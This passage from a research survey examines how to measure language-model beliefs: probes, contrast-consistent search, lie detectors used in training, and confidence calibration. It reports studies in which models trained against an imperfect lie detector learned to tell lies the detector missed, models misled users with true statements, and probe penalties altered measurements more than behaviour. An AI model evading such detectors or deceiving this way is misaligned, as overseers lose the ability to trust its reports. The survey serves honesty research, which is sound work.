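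Those left-out statements are essential because, if there are more activations than statements, some set of weights will fit almost any labels, including random ones. Probes for the same property can also differ a lot. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* describes ten probes for toxic language, each fitted to a different set of 500 replies from the same source. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So even if a probe works, its direction may not be the one that the model itself uses.

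A probe reading of 0.55 means that about 55% of the labeled statements with a similar total were true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that this percentage may differ from the model's own degree of belief, because the fitting penalizes the probe for its errors, not the model. Suppose a model is completely sure of a popular misconception, but its activations also carry signs that this is the sort of claim people get wrong. A well-fitted probe will read the claim as false, which correctly predicts the label but misreports the model's belief.

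### Finding a probe without labels

Developers can label only the claims they can check. *Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced, needs no labels. It looks for something in the activations that behaves as truth does under negation:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Save the model's activations for both versions.
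3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version, and the average "no" activations from every "no" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives the two versions readings of p⁺ and p⁻, choosing its weights to minimize the average loss over all questions.

The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

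The first term is zero when the two readings add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the readings is close to zero.

| Reading for "yes" version | Reading for "no" version | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
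| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. The third and fourth rows show that the loss also always favors extreme readings, however unsure the model is, a limitation Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out. At best, CCS shows which answer a model considers more likely, so a developer who wants to train on a degree of belief needs another measure.

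CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over the five models, four points above the corrected answers. An ordinary probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so CCS achieved nearly two-thirds of the labeled probe's improvement over chance without using labels. Rewording the prompts changed the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it changed the accuracy of the answers.

### What else a probe might find

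Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple facts about science and companies, paired with their negations. The linear probes reached a loss of only 0.002 to 0.004 but were only 53% to 56% accurate. They had found a feature other than truth that reliably flipped between a statement and its negation.

Many features flip in this way. Suppose a user's opinion comes before each question. One of the two answers agrees with the user and the other does not, so a probe for agreement would output 1 for one and 0 for the other every time, and its loss would be zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and reports experiments in which CCS found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent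 difference between the two versions, which is the final word, and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Labels help, but they do not solve the problem. The probes that failed on negated sentences in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests had been fitted with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 labeled negations about companies to the fitting data, along with the positive version of every test sentence, and the probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts. A developer could add more kinds of sentence until the probe works on all of them, but people can only label statements confidently if they know the answer, and such statements are also commonly believed and appear in many textbooks. A probe that detects whether a statement appears in many textbooks would pass every test the developer can set, but fail on the disputed claims and forecasts the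 developer wanted it for.

Newer tests give more reason for doubt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. Many of the eight probes they tested from earlier work failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A model playing a conspiracy theorist has to represent both what the character thinks and what is true. It is not obvious which of these a probe should read, but a developer who rewards a probe needs to know which one it does read.

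Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, so it could be used to check the detectors. When models lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the two activation probes and the detector based on token probabilities got sharply worse. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, at 82%, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

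A model can also mislead people using only true statements, which even a perfect truth probe would not flag. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models do this reliably, especially with guidance. For example, a model asked whether a lake is safe to swim in might truthfully reply that children swim there every summer but leave out last week's sewage spill.

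### Does the model act on the reading?

A probe's reading is a useful training target only if the model relies on what the probe reads. Researchers can test this by changing the internal state and checking whether the model's answers change.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They set up conflicts, for instance by telling the model that the BBC says the capital of France is New York and then asking for the capital. While the model reasoned about its answer, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If that run wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activations. Their measure is the share of readings that favor the true answer minus the share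 that favor the false one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

With no misleading claim, the typical score for Gemma was 0.45. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence lowered it to 0.34, and asserting that it was correct lowered it to −0.35. So the score depends on more than whether the false answer appears. The researchers then took activations that encoded the answer the model had *not* chosen and added them back at intervals while the model reasoned. This shifted the probabilities of the two answers as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the intervention, compared with 50% expected by chance.

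This is decent evidence that internal states of this kind influence answers. But the researchers counted any shift in the right direction, even one too small to change the answer. Adding a representation of New York might also make a model more likely to write "New York" without making it more inclined to think that New York is the capital of France. Because the researchers decoded the activations into text, their result does not show that models rely on the direction that a linear probe finds. A developer who wants to train on a probe should run the same kind of test on that probe.

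### Penalizing what a probe detects

A probe can be used at several points in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, apply one to the *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences to score replies. Reward models often give high scores to replies that flatter the user. Papadatos and Freedman use the probe to detect signs of sycophancy in the reward model's activations, then subtract a penalty from the score. Choosing replies by the adjusted score made several open models less sycophantic. The probe is not applied to the model that users talk to, so the method corrects the reward and involves no claim about what the trained model believes.

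*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* compares two ways of using a probe on the model itself, Gemma 3 1B. In the first, the original model writes five replies to each toxic comment, and the probe picks the most and least toxic. The model is then trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the least toxic reply more likely and the most toxic one less likely. This reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead of the probe reduced it to 11%.

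The second method trains the model to imitate toxic comments, as a developer might by training on unfiltered social media, and adds the probe's reading to the loss as a penalty. Because the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the training algorithm can calculate exactly how to change those activations to lower the reading. The penalty reduced the number of toxic replies to the 100 test prompts only from 38 to 35.

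After DPO, the probe used in training still ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 98% of the time. After training with the penalty, it did so 94% of the time, compared with 97% after the same training without the penalty. New probes fitted after the penalty training reached 97%, so toxicity was still just as detectable in the activations, though along a slightly different direction from the one the penalty had targeted. These differences are small and come from a single training run, but they are what one would expect if part of the penalty's effect was on the probe's measurement rather than on the model's behavior.

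### Rewarding corrections of doubtful claims

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which uses probes to compute the reward. Goodfire used it to train Gemma 3 12B to correct false claims in its own long answers. Checking facts normally takes an expert or a model with web search, but both are too slow and expensive to use millions of times in training, while probes are faster and less expensive.

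The researchers first had Gemma answer about 21,000 fact-heavy prompts several times each. Google's stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro split the replies into some five million claims and checked them with web search. It found no support for 23% of them. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw such claims. The researchers used all these labels to fit four probes, and training then went as follows:

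1. The policy writes a long reply.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the reply. One probe uses the copy's activations to find the factual claims, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false.
3. For each claim that scores at least 0.7, the policy writes 32 short follow-ups that try to correct or withdraw it.
4. The frozen copy processes the follow-ups, and the remaining two probes estimate how likely each correction or retraction is to be a good one.
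5. That estimate becomes the reward. Retractions can earn only about two-thirds as much as corrections, because they are easier. Standing by the claim earns nothing.

These probes are more complicated than a weighted sum. Three of them use attention to weight the tokens, and the one that finds claims is a small four-layer network.

Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, meaning claims that Gemini found to be unsupported. The counts below, averaged over three training runs, show where the reduction came from:

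| Setting | Unsupported claims per reply | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after subtracting the claims it fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part comes from inserting corrections into the reply. Once the reply includes a correction to an earlier date, the model stops building on the wrong date and seems to become more careful in general. Much of this does not require training, since inserting the *untrained* model's corrections already cut hallucinations by about 25 points. The 13 points already subtract cases where the policy "corrected" something that had been right.

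For training a model to say what it believes, the 10 points matter most because they are the only part that remains when the model answers without probes monitoring it. The change is modest, but the model didn't achieve it by saying less, since it made about 63 claims per reply both before and after. The reward scored only the follow-ups, so it never targeted this change directly.

One result supports the idea that models represent information their output doesn't reflect. The researchers asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used the grades to pick the best of the 256. Using a probe to pick instead did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Goodfire guesses at three reasons a model might not use information it has. The model may be uncertain whether the user wants accuracy, since people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident mistakes.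 Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little connection to the part that writes it.

The labels, however, came from Gemini and the web, so the probes learned to predict whether a claim would pass a fact-check. If Gemma sincerely believed that Tanganyika was deeper, the label would still be "unsupported", and the reward would train Gemma to retract the claim. This is training for accuracy through the model's activations, which may well be what a developer wants, but it would treat an honest mistake and a lie the same way. Gemini also judged the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently would not show up in the figures.

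### When an undetected lie pays best

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a less favorable case, in which the model's raters prefer a lie they don't notice. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background is that an app recommended unsuitable content to children on September 1, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

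"Deceptive" here means that the answer contradicts the background information. This makes the label clear, but the label doesn't depend on what the model believes, since a model can contradict a paragraph about an invented app without believing anything about the app.

They fitted a linear lie detector to the middle-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples. In the story behind the experiment, cheap raters judge most answers, and any answer that sets off the detector goes to an expensive rater who recognizes lies. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters by giving a truthful answer a score of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a rater prefers the lie to the truth is then

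e^(score of lie) ÷ (e^(score of lie) + e^(score of truth))

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper's text gives about 5% for the second figure, but the formula and scores yield 12%.) They trained Llama on these preferences with two methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO learns from the existing pairs of answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers of its own to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. Those rewards came from a reward model trained on the simulated preferences.

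The outcome depended heavily on the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of lies it catches:

| Training | Detector's sensitivity | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers when the sensitivity of the detector used in training fell below roughly 70% to 75%. The detector missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

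The scores alone don't explain why a detector that catches 57% of lies should fail so badly. If a model can't tell which lies will get caught, a lie earns on average

2 × (1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

where s is the sensitivity. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying pays only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. At 57%, a typical lie earns just 0.29. A model that lies 93% of the time under these conditions must have learned to tell lies that the detector is unusually likely to miss. GRPO makes this possible because the model tries out its own answers and finds out which ones score well. DPO offers no such feedback. At a sensitivity of 82%, the simulated raters preferred the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied less often than that.

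The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a sensitivity of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception under GRPO close to zero, while with a weak penalty (β below 0.05) about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a sensitivity of about 90%, the size of the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it made almost no difference. The penalty reduced deception by keeping the model close to the reference model, which was fairly honest to begin with.

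A developer can increase the detector's sensitivity by lowering its threshold, but this causes more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. Every flag leads to an expensive review, so a developer trying to save money would be tempted to choose settings at which GRPO produces models that lie.

### Why the two experiments ended differently

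Goodfire trained a model against its probes for 360 steps. The share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly withdrew rose from 13% to 36%. These figures come from grading by Gemini, whose labels the researchers had also used to fit the reward probes. Goodfire attributes much of the improvement to running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Because the probes never read the activations of the model being trained, that model can raise its reward only by writing different text.

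The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their policies learned to evade it anyway. Freezing stops a model from rearranging its activations to suit the probe. It doesn't stop the model from finding text that the probe misjudges. The toxicity penalty is the only one of the three designs below that left the first route open:

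| Design | What training rewarded | Activations that the probe read | Did the model gain from the probe's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLFR | Corrections and retractions that look successful | Frozen original model's | Sometimes, but good corrections paid just as well |
| Lie detector for raters | Answers that raters prefer | Original model's | Yes, an undetected lie paid more than the truth |
| Toxicity penalty | Imitating toxic text with a low probe reading | Those of the model in training | Yes, it could imitate the text without the penalty |

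The incentives look more important than the choice of activations. In RLFR, a false correction that the probe scores as true gets no more reward than a true correction that it also scores as true, so the policy has no particular incentive to exploit the probe's errors. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, a lie that the detector missed got twice the reward of an honest answer. A developer who trains a model to report its beliefs could be in either situation. The situation resembles RLFR if raters are indifferent between an honest "60%" and a false "90%", and Cundy and Gleave's setup if they prefer confident answers.

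RLFR does reward errors in one case. When the second probe wrongly flags a true claim, the model earns nothing for standing by the claim and at least a small reward for any clear and specific retraction. The untrained model stood by such claims 37% of the time, and the trained model almost never did. This reduced accuracy only a little, since there was only about one false alarm per reply for every six real hallucinations caught. But in these cases training taught the model to retract a true claim because a probe had flagged it, regardless of what the model believed.

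A frozen copy also goes out of date. It still processes claims as the original model would, so if the policy later learned that Baikal is deeper, a probe on the frozen copy might still treat the claim as doubtful. This was not yet a problem after Goodfire's training. When Goodfire used the reward probes to choose among the trained model's follow-ups, reading the trained model's activations led to almost the same share of fixed and withdrawn claims as reading the frozen copy's. With longer training the two readings could diverge, and the developer would then have to choose between probing an outdated model and probing activations that the policy can influence directly.

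## Whether the four measures read the same thing

If all four measures read one underlying belief, a developer could train a model on any one of them and use the others to check the result. If they read different things, the choice of measure also determines what the model will learn. This question is best tested on models not trained on any of the measures, because such training can make two measures agree when they otherwise wouldn't.

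Comparing the readings is difficult because noise in one measure can make it disagree with another measure of the same belief. Measures of different things can also agree because they both respond to something else, such as how hard the question is.

### Three measures on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence, sampling consistency and linear probes, but not paraphrase consistency. The study tested five small Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of question, three about facts and three about mathematics, with 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question type.

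The researchers asked for the models' confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a chance to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. If all three formats measured the same belief, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers decided in advance to require a rank correlation of at least 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between the number and the choice to pass.

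The stated confidence carried little information because the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites the same pattern in other small models. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90. Under these rules, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass.

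Stated confidence also had a correlation of only 0.09 with the probe. This is weak evidence that the two measure different things, because a measure that gives inconsistent results when the format changes can't correlate closely with anything else. The correlation rose to 0.83 after the researchers recalibrated the readings separately for each combination of model and kind of question, but they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between those combinations. Both readings are low on a hard test and high on an easy one, whether or not they agree on individual questions.

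The probe and sampling consistency agreed moderately in most combinations, partly because the researchers had fitted the probe to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers would differ.

### Resolution

Ghosh and colleagues separated each measure's calibration from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using a standard way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

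Here a is the overall share of answers that are right. The other two terms come from sorting the answers into bins by confidence. The calibration term is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between that share and a. Both averages weight each bin by its share of all the answers.

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right. A measure that returns 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it puts all the answers in one bin, so its resolution is zero. Another measure splits the answers into two equal bins, one with 50% right and the other with 10% right. Each bin is 20 points from the overall 30%, so the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. A perfect measure puts the right answers in one bin and the wrong ones in another, for a resolution of 0.21.

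All three measures gave usable readings for 842 test questions, which came from only 10 of the 30 combinations. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the highest possible resolution was about 0.20.

| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of the possible resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
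| Sampling consistency | 0.068 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

Sampling had twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. It also had the worst calibration error, perhaps because ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0% or 100%. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because the recalibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations, those values never went above 50%.

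Even the 0.032 may overstate how much stated confidence reveals about individual answers. A measure that assigned every question in a combination that combination's average accuracy would have some resolution across the whole set, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a combination.

Resolution is what matters for deciding which answers a person should check, but it is a less direct guide to belief. If a model firmly holds the false belief that Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Baikal, an accurate measure of that belief will give a high reading, and a high reading for a wrong answer lowers the measure's resolution. The table therefore shows that sampling is the best of the three at predicting these models' errors, but this is only suggestive evidence of how well it measures what they believe.

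### What a probe can learn from the question alone

Ghosh and colleagues fitted their probes to activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the question alone, weighted by how distinctive each word was.

In nine of the 11 factual combinations where the probe had passed the researchers' checks, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe at the probe's first working layer. So the probe's early predictions may reflect only the kind of question, such as one about an obscure person. Later layers seem to add information. At their best layers, the probes predicted disagreement on factual questions with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the classifier, though picking the best of 21 layers inflates the probes' score. On grade-school arithmetic, the probe beat the classifier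 in all four models where the comparison was possible.

A probe that detects obscure names can be useful, because an obscure name is a good reason for doubt. But it would give the same low reading for a model that was quite confident in its answer despite the name.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Token probabilities can stand in for sampling consistency when a model answers immediately. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in five small models. The largest differences came on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. In every model, the calibration error was 0.286 to 0.582 larger for stated confidence than for token probabilities.

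On four easier tests, token probabilities and stated confidence usually differed little in calibration, though stated confidence was sometimes better. On competition mathematics, stated confidence was clearly better calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports calibration errors on competition mathematics of 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence, across three models. A likely reason is that the models worked through each problem before answering, so the token probability of the final answer was high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

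Token probabilities also depend on whether the researcher uses the raw probability of the chosen letter or divides it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Dividing is like leaving evasions out when calculating credence. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In one case, it changed the error from 0.891 to 0.066 for the same model.

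### Separate directions inside the model

Miao and Ungar looked for the two quantities in the model's activations. In the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly across 50 samples. They fitted another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so their directions were almost unrelated.

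This alone would be weak evidence, because two probes for the *same* property can have different weights, as the ten toxicity probes did. So Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed each set separately from the activations. After they removed the ten for accuracy, a new probe could still explain 96% to 99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before. After they removed the ten for stated confidence, a new probe could still explain 72% to 96% as much of the variation in accuracy. Removing a quantity's own ten directions left almost nothing to predict it with, which confirms that they had found the right directions.

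The relationship also changed with the prompt. A simpler method computes each direction as the difference between the average activations for high and low values. With this method, the two directions were at best weakly aligned (a similarity of 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem.

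Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately, but fails to use it. As evidence, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then shifted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched the target. This cut Mistral 7B's calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03. The model solved the problems in a separate run, so the shift could change only its stated confidence.

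That is a good argument about accuracy, but it doesn't settle the question about belief. The accuracy probe may partly detect the type of problem, as the word classifier did with factual questions. A model can also firmly believe a wrong answer, so its stated confidence could be a poor guide to accuracy and still be a fair report of what it believes.

### Evidence for a shared quantity

The best evidence that the measures have something in common comes from an experiment on when models choose not to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes how four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then received the same questions again with an option to decline. In the first round, the researchers measured confidence both from the token probabilities and by asking the models how confident they were. The two measures correlated at only about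 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, each helped to predict which questions the model would later decline, even after accounting for the other.

Stated confidence carried information about behavior that the token probabilities lacked, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This supports using it as a measure of belief, since false beliefs also guide behavior.

The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. Gemma declined 28% of the questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the largest reduction in confidence they tried, and 7.0% when they increased its confidence.

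This shows that an internal state controls the choice, but that state may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the "confident" questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its best answer to declining, so the direction they found could partly encode a willingness to pick an answer. The first-round readings don't have this problem, because that round had no option to decline.

Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence from token probabilities. Adding one confidence measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. The researchers take this as evidence that a richer internal state underlies both measures. This is compatible with what Miao and Ungar found in Qwen, because a state made of thousands of numbers can hold two nearly separate quantities, and each measure could depend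 on a different one.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar separation when they traced Gemma's confidence ratings to the activations just after its answer. Those activations explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while six indices based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Changing the activations from which Gemma produces the first word of its answer did not affect the rating. The researchers could also decode confidence at positions where changing the activations did not affect the rating, so a probe can succeed by reading information that the model isn't using there.

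Probes would be a more convincing measure of belief if they gave the same reading however a claim was phrased. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on right and wrong answers to questions about popular misconceptions. They then tested it on new questions, using fixed templates that put phrases such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," in front of the answers. The probe gave the right answer a higher reading 92.6% of the time. This shows that the probe can handle an added opening phrase, but not that it can recognize the same claim in different words.

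The researchers also pushed activations along the probe's direction while Qwen2-7B answered questions. The error rate was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, while pushing along random directions made almost no difference. Five other models showed effects of 3 to 10 points. The probe's direction therefore somewhat influences the answers, though most of the errors remained.

Even two probes for correctness may not measure the same thing. Cho and colleagues' probes, when fitted on questions about misconceptions, had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Fitting them on several sets at once helped considerably in the instruction-tuned models.

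### Sorting the disagreements

When a probe and an answer disagree, the probe could be wrong, the model could be wrong, or the model could hold one thing and say another. Liu and colleagues sort disagreements by how confident each side is and which is right:

| Probe | Model's answer | Their label | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Confidently wrong | Model confabulation | The model answers more firmly than its internal state supports |
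| Confidently right | Confidently wrong | "Deception" | The model says something it doesn't believe, or the probe picks up clues that the model doesn't act on |
| Confidently wrong | Confidently right | Probe error | The probe reads something other than truth |
| Right on some questions, unsure on others | The reverse | Heterogeneity | The two draw on different information |

They keep the quotation marks around "deception" because they don't claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.

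On two of the paper's three sets of questions, confident contradictions were rare. The third had a fair number of "deception" cases, but also many probe errors. A weighted average of probe and answer was often more accurate than either. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked. The paper tested only GPT-J and GPT2-XL, which are very old, so the proportions are weak evidence about current models.

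The probes also did better partly because they were trained on labeled examples and the models were not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

Rewording the question can help sort a model's errors further. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in many wordings and under different sampling settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. They got another 36% wrong under every variation without expressing doubt, and they expressed doubt at some point on the remaining 2%. When the instructions also invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%.

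Different measures worked best on different errors. Methods based on what a model states were best at detecting expressed doubt and worst at detecting persistent errors. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting errors that rewording can fix. Among the methods for estimating uncertainty, those that read internal states did best on persistent errors. This pattern suggests that no single measure can replace the rest, though some groups contained only a few methods and not all of the internal ones were linear probes.

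If a model answers a question correctly in only one of many wordings, that is not much evidence that it believed the answer all along. On questions where rewording could correct a wrong answer, Gemma typically answered correctly for only 17% of the wordings and Llama for 13%. Kim and colleagues conclude only that the knowledge is *accessible*, which is safer.

With an answer key, these studies can distinguish a probe error from a wrong answer by the model. They can also show that a measure is unreliable, as Ghosh and colleagues did by changing the format, and that an error depends on wording. But when the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, they can't show whether the model believes the right answer but gives the wrong one, or believes the wrong answer while its activations also contain clues to the right one.

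A model's output and its activations can give different results on popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether answers were true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. On three ordinary sets of questions, this probability identified correct answers about as well as a reading of the activations did, with AUROCs above 0.9 for both. On misconceptions, the probability's AUROC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while the activation reading's stayed at 0.93. Cho and colleagues explain that here a signal taken from the output "encodes the belief rather than its correctness". If that is right, the output probability, not the activation reading, measures what the model believes, even though it scored lower.

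The measures may also disagree without any error or concealment, as with the model that used inverse-cube gravity in physics problems but rejected it in critiques.

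## Whether confidence should be trained on the truth or on the model's own answers

Suppose a model says "Sydney" 95% of the time when users ask for the capital of Australia, and gives the right answer, Canberra, the other 5%. If developers train its confidence on the truth, it should report about 5%, because that is how often it gets the question right. If they train its confidence on its own answers, it should report 95%, because that is how often it says Sydney. (A truth target that scores each answer separately would push its confidence in Sydney lower still, since Sydney is never right.)

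A report of 5% helps a user who wants reliable answers, because the user then knows to look up the capital. An overseer who wants to know what the model believes needs the 95%, because this model might well book flights to Sydney for a meeting at the Australian parliament, and a report of 5% would hide the false belief behind that choice. The two targets agree when a model consistently gives the right answer and conflict most when it consistently gives the same wrong one.

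### Two scores for the same number

The Brier score compares stated confidence with the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a *faithfulness* score, which compares it with the model's own confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − |stated confidence − the model's own confidence|

The score averages the gap over all the claims in a reply. If the share of samples that say Sydney counts as the model's own confidence, the two scores rank the possible reports in opposite orders:

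| Stated confidence in Sydney | Brier score (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The faithfulness target is less demanding for both models and developers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), eliminating false claims requires a model's output to match the external world, while faithful uncertainty only requires it to match the model's internal state. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration to accuracy as the exception among its examples, because a model can't compute that target without an outside source of truth. For example, developers can measure how consistently a model predicts a recession in 2050, but they can't yet check whether the prediction is right.

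### Teaching a model to report its own consistency

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models this way without using the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and, for each answer, measured the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They converted that share to a phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "certain" for anything above 90%, and had another model rewrite the answer to include the phrase. Then they trained the original model to imitate the rewritten answers.

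The training examples include every sampled answer, not only the most common one, so a model that imitated them perfectly would give each answer as often as before. In the Australian case, it would answer 95% of the time that Sydney is certainly the capital. The other 5% of the time, it would answer that Canberra is the capital but that this is impossible, because "impossible" is the phrase for any probability up to 10%. This accurately reports how the model's answers are distributed, though it sounds absurd. One of the trained models similarly answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had directed the film *Two of Us*.

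For OLMo2 13B, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78, on a version of the score where 0.5 means the model's hedges are unrelated to the consistency of its answers. It rose almost as much on two sets of questions not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. This is fairly close to what a developer of honest models wants, since the training changed what the model says about its answers but changed the answers themselves little. However, the evidence comes from short factual answers, and the method would teach a model to sound certain about a falsehood it repeats consistently.

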